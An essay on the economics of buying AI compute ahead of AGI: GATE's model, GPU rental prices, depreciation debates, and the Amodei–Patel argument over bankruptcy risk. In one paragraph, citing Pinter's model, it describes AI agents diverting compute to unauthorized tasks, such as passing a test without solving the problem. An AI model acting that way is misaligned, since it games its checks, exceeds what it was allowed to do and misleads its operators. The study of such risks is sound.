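A 50 percent chance of failure has only a modest effect because a planner will accept a large risk for the chance to make households many times richer. Even in the bad case, households have given up some consumption but still own computers that can do 30 percent of the world's tasks.

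This test leaves out uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which matters most when deciding whether to stockpile compute. The planner does not know how much AI can eventually automate, but does know how much compute each level of automation takes. Epoch AI's own range for the compute needed for full automation, from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> calculations, spans a factor of 100 million, which is too wide for anyone to be confident about the date.

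### Why a company can't copy the planner

Even if $25 trillion were the right amount for the world to invest, it would not follow that a company should buy more compute than it needs, because the company would get only part of the benefit and could lose everything.

The model has no prices, wages or interest rates. Its planner counts every gain to every household, but a company gets only what its customers pay. Dylan Patel thinks customers already keep the largest share of the value AI creates, and competition between labs could increase that share after AGI.

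Unlike a stockpiler, the planner in GATE also buys compute to make automation arrive sooner. In his challenge to Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel takes the arrival of AGI as given and asks why Anthropic doesn't want more chips when it happens. A lab that adds 1 percent to the world's compute will hardly change the date, and if it did bring AGI forward, its competitors would benefit too.

The planner can pay for new chip factories and better chip designs as well as data centers. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $25 trillion would buy 500 gigawatts, while Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 in 2026. But when factories are already running at full capacity, a company that orders more chips mostly takes them from other buyers. The purchase could still be a good deal for the company, but it adds little to the world's compute. GATE's estimate of what additional compute is worth to the world therefore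 doesn't show whether the purchase will be profitable.

Finally, the planner can't go bankrupt. Most of the spending in GATE comes well before AI produces much, and households consume less in the meantime. A company, though, has to pay its lenders and suppliers, and lead times force it to commit the money before it knows how many customers it will have. If chips lose 30 percent of their value in a year and investors want a 5 percent return, the company has to earn 35 cents in the first year for every dollar it spends on chips, plus the cost of power and staff. On $25 trillion, that would be $8.75 trillion, about a sixth of the world's wages.

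This suggests that the best level of investment for the world could be far higher than the best level for the companies investing. Economists call this a gap between social and private returns. The gap gives a company no reason to spend more than is profitable for itself, so the usual remedy is for governments to pay for part of the investment, for example by subsidizing chip factories.

### Harms that could reverse the conclusion

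Companies can also invest more than is best for society, because others bear some of the harm the companies cause. GATE leaves out harms from AI.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies one such harm. In his model, companies give compute to AI agents, which divert some of it from useful work to tasks the companies did not authorize. For example, an agent might use compute to pass a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The more compute agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each company treats that risk as fixed because its own agents add very little to it, but the risk rises when every company adds compute. Under the conditions Pinter sets out, people would be better off if all companies cut their compute slightly.

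The result can reverse when the economy has more than one sector, as in Pinter's example with software and consumer devices. If device makers add AI compute, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work on it pays better, and the agents in that sector divert less compute. In his numerical example, this reduction outweighs the extra diversion among device makers, and companies invest too little in AI for making devices.

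Pinter has no measurements of how much compute agents divert, so he asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied that agents divert fairly little compute and that the risk of a shared disaster does little to make them divert more. These answers are weak evidence, but his model does show why investment that is too low according to GATE may not be too low in reality.

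Job losses could have a similar effect. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that automates a job saves money, but the worker who loses the job then spends less, which reduces sales at other companies too. Suppose there are ten companies, and automating a job saves one of them $20 but costs each of the ten $5 in lost sales. The company that automates comes out $15 ahead, while the ten together lose $30. If they all reason this way, they automate more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

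This argument is strongest when displaced workers can't find other jobs and whoever gains from automation spends little of the money. GATE's default settings assume that displaced workers can find other jobs. Neither model can be used to measure how large the problem is in practice, but both give reasons why competing companies might buy too much compute, even while the world gets too little of the research and factory building that GATE's planner would pay for.

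### How much weight the result can bear

Epoch AI does not present GATE's output as its own forecast. At the launch in March 2025, it advised against reading the results as precise predictions, and said it was unrealistic for the planner to put 20 percent of world output into AI immediately. The default settings also produce world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that extremely unlikely, and it astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper.

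Some of the model's simplifications make investment look too attractive. It assumes that AI can replace people at physical work without robots, that training data never runs short, and that businesses adopt new AI without delay. Other simplifications make investment look less attractive than it should. The model assumes that AI does not speed up research in other fields, and some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model should allow AI to improve its own software much faster.

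Potlogea and Ho suggest that even if spending trillions more would be worthwhile, investors may hold back because they expect to capture little of the benefit, fear future taxes and regulation, or find it hard to believe that the world could change so much. Investors might also have noticed a flaw in the model. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason. They still think the result should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that the world invests too little in AI, but they add that this has to be weighed against the harms.

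A small shift seems reasonable. In GATE, investment stayed above $16 trillion even with a more cautious planner, so the result requires a substantial chance that AI can do everything, but not certainty. It also requires knowing roughly how much compute that would take. GATE assumes both, so it cannot be evidence for either.

Economists disagree about the first assumption. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include economic growth of up to 18 percent a year. Much of the difference comes from whether AI will learn to do complicated work that depends heavily on context. GATE gives people who agree with Acemoglu about that little reason to change their minds. For those who already expect AGI soon, it is a good argument that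 the world should build more compute, but they will still have to work out whether a particular company could afford to buy it early.

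## Whether chips bought early keep their value

A company that expects AGI in three years can buy its chips now, or it can invest the money elsewhere and buy them nearer the date. To decide, it can compare buying a chip today with buying the same chip in a year. If it buys today, it collects a year's rent and pays for a year of power and staff. If it waits, it earns interest on the money and then pays whatever the chip costs by that time. Buying today is better when:

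year's rent + change in the chip's resale price > interest on the purchase price + running costs

A chip's resale price usually falls. A company that uses the chip for its own work can count what it would have paid to rent one as rental income.

An H100 installed in a data center costs $50,000 or more before electricity and cooling, according to *$2 H100s*, a 2024 article by Eugene Cheah, who co-founded a company that hosts AI models. Suppose the buyer pays 10 percent interest and $3,000 a year in running costs. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use brings in $17,520 a year, or $9,520 after those expenses. Buying now is therefore better than waiting if the chip loses less than 19 percent of its value during the year. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, buying now is better if the chip loses less than 32 percent.

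An idle chip earns no rent, so storing it pays only if its price rises faster than the cost of capital. At 10 percent interest, a $50,000 chip has to be worth more than $55,000 after a year in storage.

### What newer chips do to older ones

In the March interview, Dylan Patel said that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50 to 100 percent. Suppose performance triples. The price per unit of computation then falls by a third if the new chip costs twice as much as the old one, and by half if it costs one and a half times as much. Where buyers can choose freely between the two, the old chip has to match the new one's price per unit of computation. It then loses 18 to 29 percent of its value a year, and after four years it is worth 25 to 44 percent of its original price.

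With the same interest and running costs as before, a rent of $1.94 an hour is enough to justify buying now if the chip loses 18 percent of its value a year. If it loses 29 percent, the rent must be $2.57. The true loss may be larger, because the cost of power and staff doesn't fall when an old chip's rent does. At $2 an hour, the chip in the example earns $14,520 a year after running costs. At $1 an hour it earns $5,760, so halving the rent cuts the owner's income after running costs by 60 percent.

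Patel said that if Nvidia could supply unlimited numbers of its newest chips, competition from them would cut the rental price of an H100 from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026, when Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is in high volume. The price would fall to $0.70 in 2027, when the Rubin generation is also in high volume. If we assume prices of $1.40 in 2025 and $0.50 in 2028, the chip would bring in about $49,000 over five years, against a total cost of $61,000.

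He thinks chips are too scarce for that to happen, and that an H100's rent can therefore rise as models improve. He knew of AI labs that had agreed to keep paying for H100s about two years old for another two to three years, at up to $2.40 an hour. An H100 that earned $2 an hour for two years and $2.40 for three would bring in about $98,000, twice as much as in the first case.

A chance of AGI can make it worthwhile to buy chips early. Suppose a buyer sees a one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within the year, and expects a chip to lose 29 percent of its value if it doesn't. For an idle chip to break even on average, its price would have to rise by about 166 percent if AGI came. If the owner rents the chip out at $2 an hour in the meantime, a rise of about 21 percent is enough.

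### Three years or six

Companies depreciate chips, which means their accounts spread a chip's cost over the years they expect to use it. Dylan Patel says that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argues that a GPU's life is three years or less. Patel's own cost estimate uses five years. Some cloud companies use six, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that financial analysts were criticizing them for it in late 2025.

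The choice of depreciation period can turn a reported loss into a profit. Depreciation on a $50,000 chip is about $8,300 a year over six years, or $16,700 over three. If the chip earns $14,520 a year after running costs, an owner who assumes six years reports a profit of about $6,200 before interest, while an owner who assumes three reports a loss of about $2,100, even though both have the same chip and the same cash. Burry's argument casts doubt on the profits that cloud companies report, which investors use to judge whether more chips are worth buying.

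A chip can stay useful for six years and still lose much of its value early. Under the faster decline in the example, an old chip is worth 50 percent of its cost after two years and about 35 percent after three. Depreciating it evenly over six years would put those values too high, at 67 and 50 percent, while depreciating it over three would put them too low, at 33 percent and zero. So even if new chips were plentiful, the right estimate would lie between Burry's and the cloud companies'.

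The evidence from 2026 favors longer chip lives. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, some for another four years. In October a Goldman Sachs trader, Rich Privorotsky, noted that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, was still renting at a respectable price, according to *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese report on Amazon's data centers. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in March that if AI took off, companies might still want A100s in 2030.

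But these rents were charged during a shortage. If the shortage ended in 2028, a chip bought in 2026 could lose most of its value in its third year. Burry would then be right about that chip, even though he was wrong about the H100.

### What H100s have rented for

Providers first rented out H100s in 2023 at about $4.70 an hour, and Cheah reports that startups in a hurry to train models paid more than $8. At the start of 2024 the going rate was about $2.85. By August 2024, anyone bidding for a few days or weeks of computing time could rent an H100 for $1 to $2 an hour.

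Most of that fall came from an oversupply of H100s rather than competition from newer chips, because Blackwell chips were only beginning to reach customers. Many H100s had shipped at least six months late and came online at the same time. Meanwhile, startups that had reserved clusters for three to five years found that they could adapt free open-weight models such as Llama 3 instead of training their own. They resold the hours they had paid for but no longer needed, at whatever price they could get.

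Those startups had been stockpiling compute, some with AGI in mind. Cheah says the pitch to founders and investors was that a company that got H100s sooner could build a better model and perhaps beat OpenAI to AGI. A startup that had locked in a rate of $4 an hour was paying $17,500 a year more per chip than a competitor who could rent at $2. H100 rents fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 even though AI models improved a great deal, because better models do not raise rents when there are plenty of spare chips.

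Cheah saw rents falling by at least 40 percent a year and advised readers to rent H100s instead of buying them, but rents later rose. If rents had kept falling by 40 percent a year from $2 an hour in August 2024, an H100 would have rented for about $0.72 an hour two years later, close to what Dylan Patel's example of unlimited supply implies for 2027.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
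|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70 to over $8 | Market rates during the first shortage |
| Early 2024 | $2.85 | Typical rate across several providers |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Auctions for days or weeks |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

The rows measure different things, so the table is a better guide to the direction of change than to its exact size. *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, uses SemiAnalysis data and shows a milder decline, from $3.00 in early 2023 to about $1.85 in late 2025, and then the recovery to about $2.40 by March 2026.

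SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery mainly to demand for coding agents, open-weight models and AI-generated images and video. Memory prices also contributed. They rose so fast that AI server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned orders. H100s already in use became more valuable partly because they had become more expensive to replace.

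SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find GPUs to rent and arranges some of the deals, so it benefits from a busy market, but it also gives a reason for caution. When cloud companies see rents rising, they rush to buy hardware before it gets more expensive, which makes the shortage worse. Some of the present scarcity may therefore come from companies buying ahead, as it did in 2023, and that part would disappear if they stopped.

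Cheah also worked out when a $50,000 H100 would be a good investment, assuming it was always in use and its rent gradually halved over five years. A starting rent of $2.85 an hour would return barely 10 percent a year, about what he expected from the stock market, and anything under $1.65 would lose money. If the rent falls in a straight line from $2.85, it averages about $2.14. One-year contracts paid less than that in late 2025 but more by March 2026. His advice not to buy looked right for more than a year but now looks doubtful.

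Two stockpilers with the same beliefs about AGI could have got opposite results if one bought in 2023 and the other in late 2025, because the results depended on whether chips were about to become scarce. Dylan Patel's account of rising chip values fits the period since late 2025 well, but a buyer can't use it to predict when the next glut will come.

### Why spot prices flatter an owner

Most GPU rental by value is under contract, and spot and on-demand rentals are often leftover capacity. On-demand prices are also a poor signal of demand, because providers usually leave them unchanged for long periods while the share of chips in use rises and falls. In March 2026, on-demand chips were sold out regardless of the posted price. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of a shortage. AI labs dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, which can each cover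 tens of thousands of chips.

Long contracts pay far less than shorter ones, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared deals using companies' disclosures and filings. The sums below are per megawatt of computing capacity.

| Length of commitment | Rent per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX) | $22 million to $50 million, as estimated by the bank HSBC |
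| Three years (IREN) | Over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

Jensen Huang used the top figure in October, when he estimated that a gigawatt costing $50 billion brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. Few owners could earn that much for long. Construction costs spread over five years come to between $8.6 million and $11.4 million per megawatt a year, so the cheapest five-year deal barely covers them.

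Nscale's contracts average $13.45 million a megawatt per year, or about $67 million over five years. An owner who could get $40 million a megawatt in the first year by renting short-term would need to average only about $7 million a year over the next four to earn as much. Owners sign the long contracts partly because doing so lets them borrow on better terms, and some of the deals may date from when rents were lower. Even so, owners would hardly accept a third of the short-term rent if they were confident that it would last.

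A company that believes AGI is imminent can lock in five years of compute for much less than the short-term price, but it takes on the risk that sellers accept a lower price to avoid.

### Mixed signals in late 2026

By the end of November, some owners were having trouble renting out their chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within weeks. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. SpaceX had been able to charge high prices partly because its customers could leave at short notice, but that also lets them leave when the market weakens.

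The broader price indexes rose rather than slumped. In early December, Ornn, a company that tracks GPU prices, put the rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis' figure had risen from $5.52 to $6.62. Both sets of figures come from Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. An Ornn executive said that on-demand prices had dipped once, when new rules stopped Chinese customers from using advanced chips remotely. The head of one cloud company guessed that the rules would return about a gigawatt of compute to the market, which is only about 3 percent of what Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026.

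The two indexes differ by more than $2 an hour for the same chip, so a single quote isn't very reliable. At Ornn's price, a B200 pays for itself in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). If an owner could collect that rent for a full year, buying now would be better than waiting, even if the chip were worthless by the end of the year.

Whether such rents can last depends on what AI earns. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. This is consistent with rent following what models can earn, because better software lets a chip produce more tokens. If a chip's output triples while the price per token halves, its revenue per hour rises by half.

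Phillips' other finding, that spending on AI has slowed sharply even as use has surged, is harder to dismiss. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the most. The computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If customers' spending grows more slowly than the supply of compute, the average chip brings in less revenue, and AI companies can keep paying high rents only out of their profit margins or their investors' money.

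### Chips without power

Amazon has been paying for chips that it can't yet switch on. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarizes internal emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 Blackwell racks in August and about another $3 billion each month after that. Some of its American data centers lacked the power to run them, so racks went into warehouses. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for when the racks would be installed. A spokesperson called storing finished racks near their destination "best business practice."

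Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installation, which left suppliers to finance it in the meantime. It now takes ownership earlier because competition for Nvidia's chips is fierce, according to 龙. Amazon therefore stores chips to make sure it has them when power becomes available, and it doesn't need their price to rise.

Storing racks until a data center is ready for them can be sensible, depending on how much their computing power rents for. Suppose capital costs 10 percent a year and the racks lose 30 percent of their value a year. Keeping $3 billion of racks in a warehouse then costs about $100 million a month. If running racks would repay their cost in nine months, a data center with power but no racks would miss out on about $330 million a month. Storage is then worthwhile if each month of it has at least a 30 percent chance of preventing a month's delay. At five-year contract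 rents, which are about a third as high, the chance would have to be about 90 percent.

The power shortage has also lasted longer than Amazon planned. According to Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs its AI infrastructure, the company promised Jassy in 2023 that the cloud business would have enough capacity by 2027. Amazon now expects demand to still exceed capacity in 2027.

Chips in warehouses supply no computing time, which helps explain how rents could rise while hardware piled up. The shortage of power benefits the owner of an H100 that is already running and hurts the owner of a GB300 still in its crate. It also puts the H100 at risk, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An owner with little power and a warehouse full of new racks has a reason to remove the old chips and give their electricity to the new ones. Existing leases and cooling systems can delay that, but an H100 may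 eventually be removed while it still works.

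## What happens if AGI or its revenue comes late

A company that buys compute early has to keep paying for it until the revenue arrives, whatever the chips may be worth later. Amodei's answer to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 was mostly about this risk. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, and would not go much higher because events such as a war over Taiwan could destroy the chip factories. His hunch was that it would take a year or two. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought that might take another year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would be that long.

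The delay between an AI gaining an ability and customers paying for it on a large scale is called the diffusion lag. Amodei's main example was medicine. An AI might invent a cure quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. The lag exists even in software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to set up, but a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, so startups adopt it many months before large companies do.

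Patel suspected that people blame diffusion when the real problem is that the AI can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI should be easier to take on. It can read a company's files in minutes, and a company that is happy with one copy can add more without interviewing anybody. Amodei agreed that some people use diffusion as an excuse, but he still saw the lag in his own sales. Who is right makes little difference to a buyer of compute, because in either case revenue is late and the data center bill is the same.

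### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Because data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, Amodei had to decide early in 2026 how much compute to have by then. If he trusted the trend, he could commit $5 trillion to compute, spread over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion a year, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

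The table compares that $1 trillion yearly bill with several outcomes. The third column shows how much outside money the company would need if revenue kept growing at the same rate until it covered the bill. The last column shows the total gap over five years if revenue stopped growing at the end of 2027.

| Outcome | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Outside money needed if growth continues | Five-year gap if growth stops |
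|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, on time | $1 trillion | none | none |
| Tenfold growth, five weeks late | $800 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold growth | $250 billion | $400 billion | $3.75 trillion |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100 billion | $610 billion | $4.5 trillion |

These are minimum figures because they assume that every dollar of revenue goes on compute and none on salaries.

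Amodei's $800 billion example is less alarming than he made it sound. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a company that reaches $800 billion is five weeks behind schedule, and $10 billion would cover the shortfall until revenue catches up. The company goes bankrupt only if growth stops or slows sharply. That could well happen, since another tenfold year would take revenue to $10 trillion, equal to a fifth of all wages in the world, and Amodei expected growth to slow.

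His example also leaves no profit margin. Elsewhere in the interview he supposed that $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion of revenue would need $667 billion of compute, and could still pay for it if revenue were $800 billion.

The larger errors he mentioned would be ruinous. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, even the $667 billion bill would be more than two and a half times the company's revenue. If revenue came a year late, a lab with the $1 trillion bill would have to raise about $610 billion within twelve months, just after missing its forecast by 90 percent. That sum is most of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

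A hyperscaler can survive a delay that would put a lab out of business, because its other businesses keep earning money. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) reports that when Amodei gave the interview, Amazon was planning $200 billion of capex for the year, while Anthropic had announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Amodei thought some of his competitors had never "written down the spreadsheet." He said Anthropic had bought enough compute to do well if demand was strong, though not enough for another year of tenfold growth, and that things would have to go pretty badly before it was in financial trouble.

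### Putting the geniuses to work

Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses, because the geniuses could found companies or do AI research while customers were still deciding.

This works well if customers are slow to adopt AGI, but it doesn't help if AGI itself is late. If a lab has compute ready in mid-2027 and AGI arrives in mid-2028, the lab has to pay for a year of compute with no AGI to run on it. Amodei gave this example of how a company could go bankrupt.

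Even if AGI arrives on time, its work has to bring in cash before the lab's bills fall due. A new drug company, for example, has no sales until its trials end. AI research may produce a better model, but the lab then has to sell that model too. The rejoinder works best if investors who have seen real AGI are willing to lend the lab several hundred billion dollars while it waits for revenue. They might well do so, but a lab that signs its contracts two years earlier is betting that they will lend on terms it can accept.

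Amodei also asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion would. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought it too small to justify the risk of going bankrupt first.

He finally replied that the industry as a whole was already buying as much compute as Patel thought believers in AGI should buy. He roughly estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would make about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

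Dylan Patel's August forecast of 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts for 2026 to 2028 adds up to about the same three-year total. But his yearly additions grow by a smaller percentage each year, so they would have to more than quadruple in one year to reach 300 gigawatts in 2029.

Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the trillions were for the industry, not Anthropic. He guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing $100 billion a year. He thought this looked like the plan of someone who expects trillions in revenue in ten years. Amodei said the numbers were too small but would not give the real ones. He found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching the trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he thought plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

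That slow case supports his caution better than his bankruptcy example does. In it, AGI arrives within three years of the interview, yet a lab that had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for 2028 still fails. So short timelines alone can't justify an order of that size. It is still debatable whether Anthropic should have ordered two or three times as much as it did.

### How large an order to place

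Economists have a standard way to choose how much to order when demand is uncertain and leftovers lose their value, called the newsvendor problem. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy copies in the morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Computer time is also worthless if it isn't used when it's available.

The seller weighs two costs. C<sub>u</sub> is the profit lost on each unit that customers wanted and the seller didn't have. C<sub>o</sub> is the money lost on each unit left over. Suppose the next unit has a probability *p* of going unused. Ordering it is worthwhile if:

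(1 − *p*) × C<sub>u</sub> > *p* × C<sub>o</sub>

The larger the order, the more likely the last unit is to go unused, so *p* rises until the two sides are equal. At that point:

*p* = C<sub>u</sub> ÷ (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>o</sub>)

If the result is 67 percent, the seller should order up to the 67th percentile of demand, the amount with a 67 percent chance of being enough.

In Amodei's simplified example, $50 billion of inference compute earns $150 billion, so each dollar of compute brings in $3. A lab loses $2 of profit for each dollar of compute it underbuys and $1 for each dollar it overbuys. It should therefore buy enough to meet demand up to the 67th percentile of its forecast, because 2 ÷ (2 + 1) is about 0.67.

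But the same lab spends another $50 billion on training. If every dollar of inference needs a matching dollar of training, the lab pays $2 to earn $3. For each dollar of inference compute, it then misses $1 of profit if it buys too little and loses $2 if it buys too much, so the answer falls to the 33rd percentile. A lab that would train the same model however much it sold should leave training out of the calculation, so the right answer probably lies between the 33rd percentile and the higher percentile calculated without training.

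Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40 percent chance of $100 billion in demand, a 40 percent chance of $250 billion and a 20 percent chance of $1 trillion. The table shows its yearly profit before training costs, in billions of dollars.

| Order of inference compute | If demand is $100 billion | If demand is $250 billion | If demand is $1 trillion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
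| $83 billion | 17 | 167 | 167 | 107 |
| $333 billion | −233 | −83 | 667 | 7 |

The middle order is best, which matches the choice based on the 67th percentile. If each order needs the same amount of training, the smallest is best, with an average profit of $33 billion, while the largest loses an average of $327 billion.

This lab would have to give the trillion-dollar outcome at least a one-in-three chance to justify ordering enough compute for it, or two in three if training counts. Amodei's hunch was that AGI had roughly even odds of arriving within one to three years. The chance that AGI arrives and is earning one company a trillion dollars by the end of 2027 must be a good deal lower. Someone who shares his views can therefore turn down the largest order without contradicting himself.

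The calculation changes if AGI makes each chip more valuable, as Patel expects. Compute that is needed only if AGI arrives is worth ordering when the chance of AGI exceeds the compute's cost divided by the revenue it would then earn. At $3 of revenue per dollar spent, the chance must exceed one in three. If AGI raised revenue to $10 per dollar, a chance of just over one in ten would be enough. Even somebody who thinks AGI will probably be late can therefore justify a very large order on the basis of Patel's $250,000 chip, which would rent for about ten times the present price.

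### Why the risk of bankruptcy calls for a smaller order

A lab that goes bankrupt in 2028 will not get another chance in 2029, unlike a newspaper seller, who can lose money one day and try again the next. The lab loses its staff, its customers and whatever it would have earned from AGI.

The rule can include that loss. Suppose bankruptcy would destroy $500 billion of future value, and each extra $1 billion of compute raises the chance of bankruptcy by 0.1 percentage points. Every dollar ordered then carries an additional expected cost of 50 cents, and the best percentile becomes:

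*p* = (C<sub>u</sub> − 0.5) ÷ (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>o</sub>)

The 67th percentile drops to the 50th, and the 33rd to the 17th. The change would be smaller for a lab with $100 billion in the bank, because the same mistake would be less likely to put it out of business.

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A startup with little to lose may therefore want to order far more compute than the rule recommends, since its owners keep the gains if AGI comes, while its lenders and landlords bear most of the loss if it doesn't. Cloud companies know this, so they have good reason to ask risky customers to pay in advance.

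Amodei described profit margins as the buffer between buying too much and buying too little. Under the newsvendor rule, a lab that earns $5 instead of $3 per dollar of inference compute can buy enough to meet the 80th percentile of its demand forecast. He also said that business customers are less fickle than consumers, which should make demand easier to forecast and the worst outcomes less bad.

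### Buying in stages

A lab can buy some compute now, see how much customers pay for it, and then decide whether to buy more. Economists use the term "real option" for the ability to invest later without an obligation to do so.

Suppose a lab can buy a data center for $100 billion. There is a 30 percent chance that AGI makes it worth $250 billion, and otherwise it is worth $40 billion. Buying now gains $3 billion on average, but there is a 70 percent chance of losing $60 billion. If the lab can wait a year to see whether AGI arrives, it buys only if AGI does arrive. Even if the delay cuts the data center's value in that case from $250 billion to $200 billion, waiting gains $30 billion on average and the lab never loses money.

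However, many other companies will want compute in the good case too. If the price has risen to $180 billion by then, waiting gains only $6 billion on average, and above $190 billion the lab would have done better to buy immediately. This is the best argument against waiting, and it is why Dylan Patel urges buyers to commit before others see what compute is worth.

A deposit can solve much of the problem. If the lab pays a nonrefundable $10 billion for the right to buy the compute for $100 billion in a year, it gains $20 billion on average and can lose no more than the deposit. Google has partly done this by paying early for turbines and future data center sites. These payments secure the parts of a data center that take longest to get, but don't lock in the price of the chips.

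In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that uncertainty would push investors to buy compute in stages, increasing it about tenfold at a time and looking at the returns before going further. One sign of their caution was the disbelief that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman met when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

But bigger stages take longer. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of lead time, because the lab runs into a different limit each time.

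| What the lab has to do | Size of its investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

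OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected the cluster around 2035. It was confident that longer lead times would delay the cluster but unsure by how much, and said each tenfold step might add only four months.

Long lead times are a problem because forecasts are less accurate further into the future. If a lab's revenue is $10 billion and grows between fivefold and tenfold a year, it will be $50 billion to $100 billion after one year, $250 billion to $1 trillion after two, and $1.25 trillion to $10 trillion after three. Each extra year of lead time doubles the ratio between the top and bottom of the range.

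The buildout since then has only partly matched the estimate. Data centers are going up faster than the table implies; Amazon, for example, has finished one in eight months. Power is slower, as Amazon's warehouses full of racks and CoreWeave's unused power contracts show. Chip factories still take two to three years.

Growth has not clearly slowed yet. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Dylan Patel's forecast implies that the gigawatts added each year will rise by 67 percent in 2027 and only 40 percent in 2028.

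Investors have been less patient than Epoch AI expected. According to Ma, Alphabet planned in February 2026 to spend up to $185 billion on capex that year, and Meta up to $135 billion. By the autumn, Alphabet had added $20 billion to its plan and Meta $10 billion, and Alphabet's commitments for later years had multiplied. The cloud companies could point to fast-growing sales as evidence of demand, but they signed for the next stage long before they had built the last one or seen what it earned.

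### Resale and short leases

A lab that has ordered too much compute can rent out the surplus. In the newsvendor example, a lab that recovers 80 cents on each dollar of unused compute can safely order up to the 91st percentile of demand. If it recovers only 30 cents, it can safely order up to the 74th.

Reselling compute is harder than reselling most commodities. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) reports that an AI company usually buys compute by phoning a cloud provider and asking for a price. Two companies, OneChronos and Auctionomics, were planning an exchange where any buyer could also resell compute. Bidders could ask for an uninterrupted block of time, or offer to take more hours on H100s if B200s were too expensive. Kelly Littlepage, who runs OneChronos, has an interest in promoting the exchange, but he made a sound point when he told Salmon that being unable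 to resell an asset can badly reduce its value.

An exchange would help most when one lab has too much compute and another has too little. It would help far less if AGI were late for everybody, because all the labs would try to sell at the same time. Something similar happened in 2024, when startups resold reserved H100 hours at whatever price they could get.

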